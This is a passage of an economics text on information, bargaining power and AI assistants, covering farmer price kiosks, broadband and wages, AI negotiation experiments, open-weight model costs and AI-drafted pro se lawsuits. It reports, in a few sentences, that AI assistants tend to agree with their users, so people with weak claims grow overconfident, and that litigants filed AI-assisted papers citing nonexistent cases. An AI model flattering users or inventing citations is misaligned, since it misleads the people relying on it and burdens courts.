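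### When another buyer turns up

Soybean farmers in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh got price information and a new buyer at about the same time. In October 2000 ITC, a large company best known for cigarettes, began to install internet kiosks in villages, eventually setting up about 1,700. Farmers could look up prices at the kiosks and sell their soybeans to ITC at its warehouses instead of at the government-regulated wholesale markets, where local traders bought the crop.

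In *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India* (2010), Aparajita Goyal compared districts that got kiosks earlier with those that got them later. Where kiosks opened, the price in the old wholesale markets rose by 1% to 3%, and farmers planted roughly a fifth more soybeans. Farmers who never sold to ITC gained too, because the traders now had to pay enough to keep them. Goyal's results can't separate the effect of the information from that of the new buyer, since the kiosks brought both, but comparison with West Bengal suggests that the buyer accounted for most of the gain. ITC opened the kiosks to buy soybeans without paying the traders' commissions, and a district that came to depend on ITC alone would again have a buyer able to keep prices low.

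A second market does not guarantee that price information will help. *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) reports a randomised experiment in 100 villages in Maharashtra, where many farmers sell directly to wholesale buyers. Some farmers received text messages with prices and weather forecasts from a commercial service, Reuters Market Light. They said they used the messages, and a few seem to have chosen different markets or graded their crops more carefully. But the messages had no statistically significant average effect on the prices farmers received. One likely reason is that these farmers already had a fair idea of the price. Another is that prices in nearby markets may not have differed enough to justify a longer trip.

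African evidence is mixed too. Jenny Aker and Marcel Fafchamps (2015), in *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets*, found that phone coverage in Niger narrowed the differences between markets in the prices farmers got for cowpeas, which spoil fairly quickly, but not for millet and sorghum, which store well. It did not raise the average price farmers received for any of the three crops. In an experiment in Ghana, however, text messages with market prices raised yam farmers' earnings by several percent. Some neighbours who received no messages also gained, apparently because traders couldn't tell who was informed. This is the best evidence here for the optimists, because information improved farmers' terms without any new buyer. Yam farmers in Ghana often take their crop to market and bargain there with several traders, which potato farmers in West Bengal could not easily do.

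Knowing prices elsewhere helps a seller get a better one only if another buyer pays more and the difference covers the cost of getting there. In Jensen's trials, a 28-foot boat carrying 300 kilos used an extra 30 litres of fuel on a 30-kilometre trip. At 15 rupees a litre, that comes to 1.5 rupees a kilo. With only 30 kilos on board, the same trip would cost nearly 15 rupees a kilo, more than the price in any of the markets on that January morning in 1997. The distant buyer must also be willing to deal with a stranger, and the seller must not owe his catch or crop to a lender at home. If all these conditions hold and the local buyer knows it, he may raise his offer, and nobody needs to travel. A phone call or text message can tell the seller about the higher price, but the other conditions depend on boats, roads, credit and the law.

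### Broadband in the office

In rich countries, roads are good and most workers can apply for a job across town without asking anyone's permission. Easier access to information might therefore help them more, and it did raise wages for some. Around 2000, the Norwegian government set out to bring broadband to the whole country, but limited funding delayed it by years in some municipalities. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used these delays in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015) much as Jensen had used the phone towers.

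Akerman and colleagues found that where coverage grew by 10 percentage points, the wages of workers with a college degree rose by about 0.2%, while those of less educated workers fell slightly. Going from no coverage to full coverage would add about 2% to a graduate's pay. The gain was modest and went to people who were already better paid. They attribute this to broadband helping with work that calls for judgement, such as analysing a problem or persuading a client, while taking over routine work such as filing and passing on information. In the terms used earlier, broadband complemented managers and made clerks easier to replace. Because the study compared groups of workers with each other, its results do not show how much of the gain the firms' owners kept.

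The gains were also uneven across places. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein, 2012) covers American counties between 1995 and 2000. Wages grew substantially faster where businesses adopted advanced internet technology, but only in the roughly 6% of counties that were already rich, populous and well educated and had many firms that relied on computers. Elsewhere, the study found no connection between adoption and wage growth. This is a correlation over five boom years, and weaker evidence than the Norwegian study, but the pattern resembles the printing press's effect on ports.

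*How Broadband Internet Affects Labor Market Matching*, by Manudeep Bhuller, Andreas Kostøl and Trond Vigtel, gives the optimists more support. It studies the same Norwegian rollout from the job seeker's side. As broadband spread, employers posted more vacancies online and filled them faster. Unemployed people found work sooner, at higher starting wages, and stayed in their jobs longer. The internet helped them much as phones helped Kerala's fishermen, because other employers within reach wanted to hire. It also helped employers, who left fewer posts empty, as phones had helped fish buyers.

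Poorer people can gain from a cheap internet connection of their own. In 2011 the American cable company Comcast began to offer low-income families broadband for about $10 a month, and George Zuo (2021), in *Wired and Hired*, found that employment and earnings rose among eligible people where the offer was available. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that brought fast connections to African countries at different times. Employment rose, including among less educated workers, partly because new firms opened and existing ones exported more. This result seems at odds with Norway's. A plausible reason is that in Norway the office jobs already existed and broadband changed which workers were useful in them, whereas in much of Africa the connection helped to create new jobs.

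### Anyone can publish, anyone can sell

Early enthusiasts also predicted, partly correctly, that the internet would spread audiences and incomes more widely, since a website costs far less than a newspaper or a shop. Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Duncan Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, studied a clothing retailer that sold the same goods at the same prices through a printed catalogue and a website. Online customers bought more of the obscure items, probably because a search box made them easier to find.

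Self-publishing gave writers a new outside option when dealing with publishers. A publisher typically pays an author about a quarter of what it receives for an e-book. Since 2010 Amazon has paid self-published authors 70% of the price of most e-books, minus a small delivery charge. Joel Waldfogel and Imke Reimers found in *Storming the Gatekeepers* (2015) that books that were originally self-published made up about a tenth of the American bestseller list they examined by the early 2010s, and a much larger share of the romances on it. Most of those authors could never have got a publishing deal. But they reached their readers through Amazon's shop, and Amazon sets the royalty.

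Very few people make a living this way, however. Spotify, the largest music streaming service, reported that about 66,000 artists each generated at least $10,000 in royalties on it in 2023, before record companies and other rights holders took their share. Around ten million people had uploaded music. Many of them are hobbyists who never expected an income, so the ratio understates a working musician's chances. Even so, the number of artists earning that much falls far short of the hope that cheap distribution would support a large middle class of artists.

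The internet's effect on income inequality in music is harder to determine. In *Rockonomics* (2019), the economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. His earlier estimate for 2003, when hardly anyone streamed music, was already 56%. Large arenas, television and expensive tickets must therefore have caused most of the rise, although people who blame streaming often cite it.

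The evidence of concentration is stronger for audiences. Matthew Hindman's *The Internet Trap* (2018) reports that about a third of all web visits go to sites owned by ten firms. Much of Hindman's explanation involves physical capital. Large sites load faster because their owners have built data centres and private networks, and they can test thousands of small changes on their visitors to see which ones bring people back. Small differences in how often people return compound daily into very large differences in audience. A local newspaper can therefore lose readers to a site that loads half a second faster, even though publishing worldwide costs it almost nothing.

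Online shopping shows most clearly how the gain gets divided. Independent sellers account for about 60% of the items sold in Amazon's store. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that many of these sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue in fees, including commission, advertising, storage and delivery. Sellers would have to pay somebody for storage and delivery anyway, so only part of this is economic rent. How much depends on the sellers' alternatives. A seller can open her own online shop in an afternoon, but then she has to pay for advertising, usually to Google or Meta, so that customers can find it.

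## Assistants that buy, sell and haggle for people

The callers in West Bengal could tell a farmer the wholesale price of potatoes, but they couldn't find him a buyer or bargain with one. An AI assistant can do some of both. It can list goods for sale, contact strangers, make offers and close a deal while the person it works for does something else.

### A market for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, did all the trading. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted to bargain. Each employee then got an assistant with $100 to spend. The assistants took turns, in random order, to post an item, make an offer or accept one. They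 agreed to deals without checking with anyone, and the employees could not step in.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know until the end which copy would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where the assistants had agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that one man's assistant had bought for him even though he already owned the same one.

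People were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the gap between their results is good evidence about the models themselves. In markets with both models, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the average price was about $20 and the median $12. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. In the $65 sale, the seller's assistant asked for $75 and the buyer's offered $55 before they agreed on the midpoint.

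Anthropic found that telling an assistant to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found instructions to matter more. If its result holds up, a person with a weaker model can't make up for the disadvantage by giving better instructions.

The people who got worse deals mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Anthropic showed the results to 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. The difference was two or three dollars an item, which is hard to spot when the items also differ.

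The participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, who traded small things with colleagues using money the company gave them. Some asked their assistants to be nice. A landlord or a car dealer would behave differently. None of the 186 real deals involved Haiku assistants, so the price gaps depend on the mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. Since the assistants chose whom to deal with, Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could be quite different where more is at stake.

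### When both sides have an assistant

Suppose a bike's owner would accept anything above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between gives them a combined gain of $40, and haggling only decides how they split it. At $60, each gains $20. If the seller gets a good assistant and the price rises to $68, the seller gains $28 and the buyer gains $12. If the buyer then gets an equally good assistant, the price returns to $60, but both are now paying for a subscription. If either one cancelled, that person would be $8 worse off on the next sale.

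Haggling is zero-sum in this sense, but assistants can still make both sides better off by arranging sales that would not otherwise have happened. Many of the 186 deals were probably like this, since the goods had been sitting in people's homes. When Anthropic asked participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Opus users seem to have won some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If Opus had instead created deals that Haiku would have missed, a market where everyone had Opus should have had more deals overall. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three, two of which mixed Opus and Haiku users, averaged about 199. Four small markets can't settle this, though.

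Most people, however, do not start as equals, since a household usually buys from a company with a pricing department. An assistant that raised the household's share of the surplus would take money from the company, which is the gain optimists hope for. That gain would last until the company bought a better assistant, whose cost it could spread over thousands of customers. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different items, so the difference between the buyers' models explains only part of the gap.

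### A simulated car-rental market

Most companies post a price and a contract instead of haggling, and they can change both once customers start using assistants. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated this response in a car-rental market where language models played the renters, their assistants and six competing sellers.

The sellers advertised a car at about $70 a day that cost them $80 a day to provide, and made up the difference with two charges. They charged up to $15 for refuelling unless the renter filled the tank, which software can't do. They also pre-selected an add-on package costing up to $12. The renter could cancel it online in two minutes, but only before a deadline stated deep in a twenty-clause agreement. Renters who ended up without a car paid $120 for taxis.

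After a period without assistants, half of the 200 renters got one. Huang and Xiao copied each market to compare the same renters on the same days with and without assistants. In some copies, the sellers had to keep their old terms. In others, they could change the daily rate and the fees, hide the fees deeper in the contract, or make it harder to cancel. The study covered 30 markets.

Renters whose assistants could cancel the add-on for them spent $13.70 less per renter-day when sellers could not change their terms. The saving fell to $8.70 once sellers could respond. About $5 of that came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from having a car, because unassisted renters failed to get one on about 15% of days and took taxis instead.

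The assistants cost sellers $4.30 in lost fees per rental. Sellers recovered about 55% of that, with a margin of error from roughly 25% to 85%, by raising the daily rate by $4.40. The increase alone would have more than replaced the lost fees, but sellers also cut the fees that other renters were still paying, and about a fifth of the time a seller charged no fees.

In theory, assistants could raise prices for renters who don't have them. If a hidden fee brings in $10 per customer, a company can advertise a rate $10 below its costs. When half of its customers use assistants to avoid the fee, it brings in only $5 per customer on average, so the rate has to rise by $5. Everyone pays the higher rate, but only customers with assistants save the $10 fee. A simpler version of the market, in which everyone followed fixed rules, predicted that unassisted renters would pay $3.60 more a day. In the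 language-model markets they paid only $0.40 more, with a margin of error from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. The higher rate hurt them, but when sellers dropped a fee, they dropped it for everyone, including renters without assistants.

This result depended on how the sellers behaved. When a different language model played every role, the sellers charged few fees to begin with, and unassisted renters were $4.70 a day better off. In another version, sellers kept their fees high and made cancelling harder in about half of the shops. Unassisted renters paid $5.60 more in that version, but the estimate is too noisy to rely on.

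The simulated renters also behaved unlike real people. They read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas studies that track real shoppers find that 0.1% to 1% open a software licence. Because they read so much, they failed a realism test that Huang and Xiao had set in advance. Even so, they cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. Real people mostly never see the clause, so they might gain more from an assistant that cancels the add-on. They might gain less from one that makes sure they have a car, because few people spend a whole day failing to book one. The $8.70 figure is therefore not a forecast for real customers.

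A simulation can run the same day twice, once with sellers who respond and once with sellers who can't, which is nearly impossible with real companies. It can also show that a theory's prediction is not inevitable, as this one did for the burden on unassisted renters. But it can't show whether real rental companies would defend their fees or drop them, and the outcome for unassisted renters depended on that. It also didn't test concentrated ownership, because competition among its six sellers kept any of them from raising its rate very far. A company that owned every rental car at an airport could charge close to the $120 that taxis cost, and an assistant that read the contract perfectly would make little difference.

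### Better assistants and blocked assistants

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines what happens when some people have better assistants than others. It distinguishes availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use an assistant at all, given its price, the languages it works in, local law and the person's own skills. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability and access to outside systems such as a bank account or a booking site. Quantity is how many assistants a person can run at once.

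Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI assistants matters more than earlier gaps in access to technology, because people can hand over whole tasks and assistants can compete directly with each other. A property company could negotiate separately with 10,000 tenants at once and learn which offers they accept, while each tenant would have one assistant and one lease to learn from. Extra assistants do not always help, since many copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get a basic assistant, but they expect inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. They also say that a cheap assistant may be good enough for many everyday tasks, and that assistants working for consumers could counteract manipulative selling.

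The assistants in the rental market experiment ran on a fairly small model, yet they raised the share of add-ons cancelled in time from 36% to 97%. Cancelling involved no bargaining, so the assistant only had to be competent. In Project Deal, it had to be better than the other side. The two experiments suggest that a cheap assistant is probably enough to cancel a subscription, fill in a benefits form or spot an overcharge, but that its value in a negotiation depends on what the other party is using.

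Cheap assistants might also reduce the power of platforms such as Amazon and Google. A shopper who asks an assistant to find a kettle doesn't see the search results where Amazon's sellers pay to advertise. The assistant can also search ten shops almost as easily as one. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, add that assistants can work across services, making it easier to leave any one of them, and can help people with the same complaint find each other.

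Platforms can respond by refusing to let assistants in. In the rental simulation, a seller that accepted cancellations only by phone cut the assistants' success rate to 13%. Amazon restricts automated access in its terms of service and has sued the AI company Perplexity. By July 2026, a preliminary injunction in that case pointed towards a rule that an assistant needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues instead propose letting anyone entitled to use a service do so through an assistant. The assistant would have to identify itself, and the platform could restrict it only to prevent a concrete harm. US Senator Mark Warner released a similar draft bill for discussion in June 2026.

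Platforms object that visits from assistants cost them money. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an assistant can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person with the same request, and assistants don't look at the advertisements that pay for free websites. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people block advertisements, and that websites could charge assistants small fees. This answer works better for a large shop than for a small newspaper. Assistants threaten the part of a platform's power that comes from controlling what people see, but even if the courts required Amazon to admit every assistant, its warehouses and delivery vans would still be hard to match.

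### Renting from the assistant's owner

An assistant that helps its user deal with Amazon still belongs to another company, which has bargaining power of its own. Suppose an assistant is worth $100 a month to a user, and a rival that costs $20 would be worth $90 to her. The rival would leave her $70 ahead, so the first company can charge up to $30 before she is better off switching. If switching would also cost her the equivalent of $15 a month, because the assistant holds her records and connections to her accounts, the limit rises to $45. The rival protects her by limiting the price, and a low price today is a poor guide to the price once she depends on the service. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with the fewest other resources will probably rely on assistants most, so price rises and interruptions would hurt them most.

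Companies also cap how much subscribers can use their assistants and charge more for higher limits, because every answer takes up time on a chip. Someone who asks a few questions a day may never notice the cap, but a person whose assistant watches property listings around the clock or negotiates with twenty sellers at once is much more likely to reach it.

Some models are not sold to the general public. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. These restrictions exist to prevent misuse. They don't affect a tenant arguing about a deposit, but they do affect a self-employed security tester who doesn't qualify for Mythos. Uren (2026) argues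 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models are catching up so fast that limiting such abilities to trusted users no longer works.

Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. Relative quality matters in a negotiation, so a developer could gain an advantage over everyone who rents the second-best model by keeping the best one for itself or for a few large customers. There is no public evidence that any developer does this to its own subscribers, but subscribers would have trouble detecting it. The Haiku users in Project Deal did not notice that they had a weaker model, even after seeing the results.

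Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility of a publicly provided assistant, or a subsidy for private ones. Either would improve the outside option of people who can't afford a good subscription. But they warn that if a government guaranteed access through a single provider, it could lock people in and weaken competition.

### Open-weight models as another supplier

The other alternative, open-weight models, already exists. Once someone has downloaded one, its maker can't raise the price of that copy or take it back. In 2023 such models were a poor substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives Meta's Llama 2 little more than half the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older of OpenAI's two main models that year.

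The best open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's files on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

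Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Open models may do better on public tests partly because their developers have trained them on similar questions. The longer figures are probably a better guide to the lag on a person's own problems, which appear in no test.

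Even a ten-month lag would matter little for most household tasks. Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, came out in November 2025, so by these measures anyone can now download a model at least as good. But a company they negotiate with could be using a newer one.

Running the best open models is the harder part. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot's website. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. AMD (2026) ran one copy on eight of its data-centre chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, which ran it on 32 older Nvidia H100s. Renting them all cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month. Split among a thousand households, that is $46 each, more than twice the price of a standard $20 subscription, before paying anyone to maintain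 the system.

Some households can afford to run smaller models. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests in which a $4,000 desktop computer ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B at about 20 tokens (word fragments) a second, several times faster than most people read. Huang and Xiao used a compressed version of the same model for their renters and assistants, so a machine like this could probably do the cancelling. But $4,000 would also pay for a $20-a-month subscription for more than 16 years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier, so people who buy their own machine get steadily better assistants without paying a provider.

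Most people who want an open model will rent one from a hosting company. Any company with enough chips can offer the same model, which should keep prices close to cost. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. But Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), from a software company that tracks model prices, found that an open model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets by the end of October, down from 41% in June, because closed models had become better value. The threat of losing customers to open models may have pushed the makers of closed models to improve their value, much as ITC's warehouses forced soybean traders to pay more. Competition among the closed companies could also explain Village's figures.

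The few companies that spend large sums training open models and then give them away could also stop. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If new releases stopped, copies that people had already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind each month. Open models also compete only with the makers of closed ones. Hosting companies need the same kinds of chips as OpenAI and Anthropic, so if chips became scarce, chip owners could charge more whichever model people chose.

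## People who sue without a lawyer in US courts

Unlike Amazon, which can refuse to deal with a customer's assistant, American federal courts can't refuse new cases. Anyone may bring a case without a lawyer, a right that Congress wrote into law in 1789. The right was of little use to most people because they could not write a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

A federal complaint must show that the dispute belongs in federal court, usually because it turns on a federal law or because the parties come from different states and are fighting over more than $75,000. It must also name a legal theory and give enough facts to make the claim plausible, a stricter standard than most state courts apply. If it falls short, the other side asks the judge to dismiss the case, often before anyone has looked at the evidence. The filing fee is $405, and courts can waive it for people who can't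 pay. A lawyer costs far more, and one who works for a share of the winnings will turn down a case that is small or hard to win.

An AI assistant can ask what happened, suggest which laws apply, draft the complaint and explain what to do when the other side responds. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a Google software manager who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and one suit has since partly survived the university's attempt to have it dismissed.

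### Nearly twice as many suits

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. People without a lawyer ("pro se" litigants) appeared in about 11% of cases for nearly two decades, then in 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers barely changed.

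Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number representing themselves roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into a simple and a complex group, based on how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and hardly moved in the complex group, which includes patents and product liability. Much of the early work in a civil rights case is describing what happened in the right form, but a patent case needs technical experts and a long exchange of evidence, which a well-drafted complaint cannot replace.

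Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of the 1,600 complaints, and the source archive contains too few by people without a lawyer, so the results are better evidence of AI use in federal complaints generally than of AI use by self-represented plaintiffs.

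The new cases ended much like the old ones. About the same share closed within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of those, up from 60% before AI, and 23% settled, up from 20%. Self-represented litigants lost 13% outright, down from 19%, and won fewer than 1%, as before.

### Complaints that read like AI

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares self-represented plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written with those whose complaints did not, using 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025 in civil rights and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes. It scores each complaint on three features that AI text tends to have: sentences of more even length, a more varied vocabulary, and more of certain words that AI models favour. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so the study measures the increase over that baseline. Among complaints written without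 a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

The high-scoring complaints looked more professional, with about 6 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others. Nearly 48% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the high-scoring cases that reached a clear judgment, against 8.4% of the others, but the 6.4% is three wins out of 47, far too few to show a difference.

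Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations, which the data can't separate. Federal judges want specific facts, but assistants more easily supply citations. Easier drafting also lets people file weaker cases that they would once have dropped. And assistants tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may become more confident when a lawyer would have advised against suing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that a model's high score on legal tests is a poor guide to how well it helps people without lawyers, because they don't know the procedure and give the model worse information.

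The dismissal gap is weaker evidence against assistants than it looks. The method identifies only people who paste in an assistant's text, so someone who uses an assistant to understand the rules and then writes in her own words counts as not using AI. Inexperience may also explain some of the gap, since 79.4% of the high-scoring complaints came from plaintiffs new to the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others.

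That last figure supports the optimists' case, because it suggests that assistants are bringing in new people and not just helping habitual litigants sue more often. These newcomers don't seem to be especially poor. People with high-scoring complaints were about as likely as others to have the fee waived, and among all self-represented plaintiffs the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson describes the result as "access to drafting", which is less than access to a remedy.

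### Judges' time

Each complaint needs a judge, and judges' time is still limited. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. Interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, according to Shah and Levy. Judges must also read a self-represented person's papers generously and look for a valid claim behind the technical mistakes, which takes longer than reading a lawyer's papers.

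By spring 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearing dates) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The increase came partly from more cases and partly from more entries per case, which rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides also rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5, probably because lawyers also use AI to draft.

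Deciding a case takes both a complaint and a judge's attention, just as making bread in the village bakery takes both flour and an oven. When flour became cheap, the oven's owner could charge more. A court still charges $405 to file a case, so nobody profits from the shortage of judges' attention, which would have to result in longer waits or less attention to each case. Longer waits would favour the side that can hold out longer, which is rarely the plaintiff in a suit against an employer or a bank.

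So far the waits have not grown, at least in cases filed up to 2025. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, despite the added workload. But the number of cases is still rising. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the court's chief magistrate judge expects twice the usual number of civil cases this year, because of both immigration petitions and AI-assisted suits.

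### Did AI cause the rise?

Neither study can show that it did. ChatGPT became available across the country on the same day, so there are no courts without it to compare, whereas researchers could compare places in Kerala with and without phone towers. In Law360's report, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that people now use AI to write everything. Finding AI-written text in complaints doesn't show that people wouldn't have sued without AI.

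Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes. Household debt and missed payments have risen since 2021, and people in money trouble end up in court without lawyers. Filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, by 42% between 2008 and 2012 on the essay's reading of Shah and Levy's own data. Tashea's figure from court statistics is only 13% for 2007 to 2013, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the years and source chosen. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people, which left more people to sue for themselves.

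The essay also challenges the detector's reliability, because the accuracy test of Pangram that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal writing. Stanford HAI's later *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* supports this criticism, describing a detector that flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. However, Shah and Levy's detector flagged almost nothing from before 2023, so false alarms cannot explain the rise they found.

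Shah and Levy acknowledge that their study is descriptive, but argue that the timing of the rise, its spread across all but six states and its concentration in simple cases are hard to explain without AI. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards, and that the rise remained after controlling for district, case type and the pandemic.

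None of those adjustments accounts for the economy, but two other findings suggest that hardship was not the main cause. People who fall behind on their debts mostly appear in court as defendants, yet the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. If poverty were driving people to sue, the share with fee waivers should also have risen, but it did not. The cuts at federal agencies could explain some of the jump in 2025 but not the one in 2024. AI probably accounts for much of the rise, though not necessarily all of it. About a third of self-represented suits filed since ChatGPT's release are in excess of the earlier average, but the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Cohen-Sasson's sample rose by only 14 percentage points. Either most people's use of AI leaves no trace in the text, or something else also contributed to the rise.

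### What a losing suit is worth

A plaintiff can gain from suing without winning, since most companies would rather pay something than fight. Suppose a former employee has a 5% chance of winning $50,000, so her claim is worth $2,500 on average. If preparing the suit costs her $5,000, the company can ignore her threat to sue. With an assistant, it might cost $500, fee included, which leaves her $2,000 ahead on average. Fighting would cost the company $20,000 for lawyers plus the $2,500 it can expect to pay her, or $22,500 in total. Both sides would therefore gain from any settlement between $2,000 and $22,500, and splitting the gain equally gives $12,250. In the bargaining formula, her suit has lowered the company's outside option.

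This depends on how much the company would have to spend to end her case. If a single $4,000 motion would end it, the equal split falls to $4,250. An employer that expects many such suits may also refuse to settle any of them, to avoid attracting more.

Employers' lawyers do report higher costs. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a finding by the law firm Fisher Phillips that self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025. Another firm, Seyfarth Shaw, counted 69% more self-represented suits under the Fair Housing Act in federal courts in the first nine months of that year. A Fisher Phillips partner said that the self-represented employment cases cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical ones, because the plaintiffs file more motions, fight harder over evidence and demand larger settlements. A Seyfarth partner described getting replies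 to her filings within an hour. These firms earn their living by defending employers, and the cost estimate is one partner's impression. Even if the estimate is right, an extra 15% would add $3,000 to the company's costs in the example and $1,500 to the settlement.

There is no good evidence on how much companies actually pay in response to larger demands, because the parties usually keep the amount private and neither court study has it. The studies do show more settlements. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the number settled rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Georgetown Law's essay also emphasizes slightly better odds, with fewer outright losses and more settlements, while Shah and Levy see outcomes that have hardly changed. Either way, several hundred more cases now settle each quarter, which is a real gain for the plaintiffs if the sums are worth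 having, even if nobody's chance of winning has improved.

But some people would have done better with a lawyer. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer quoted by Law360, describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The judge struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Judges have also fined at least 24 self-represented people in the US for misusing AI since mid-2023, more than half of them between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Strom. The largest penalty was over $66,000, against a man who was suing for the rights to web addresses such as "a.com" and kept citing cases that did not exist.

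### Tenants and debtors

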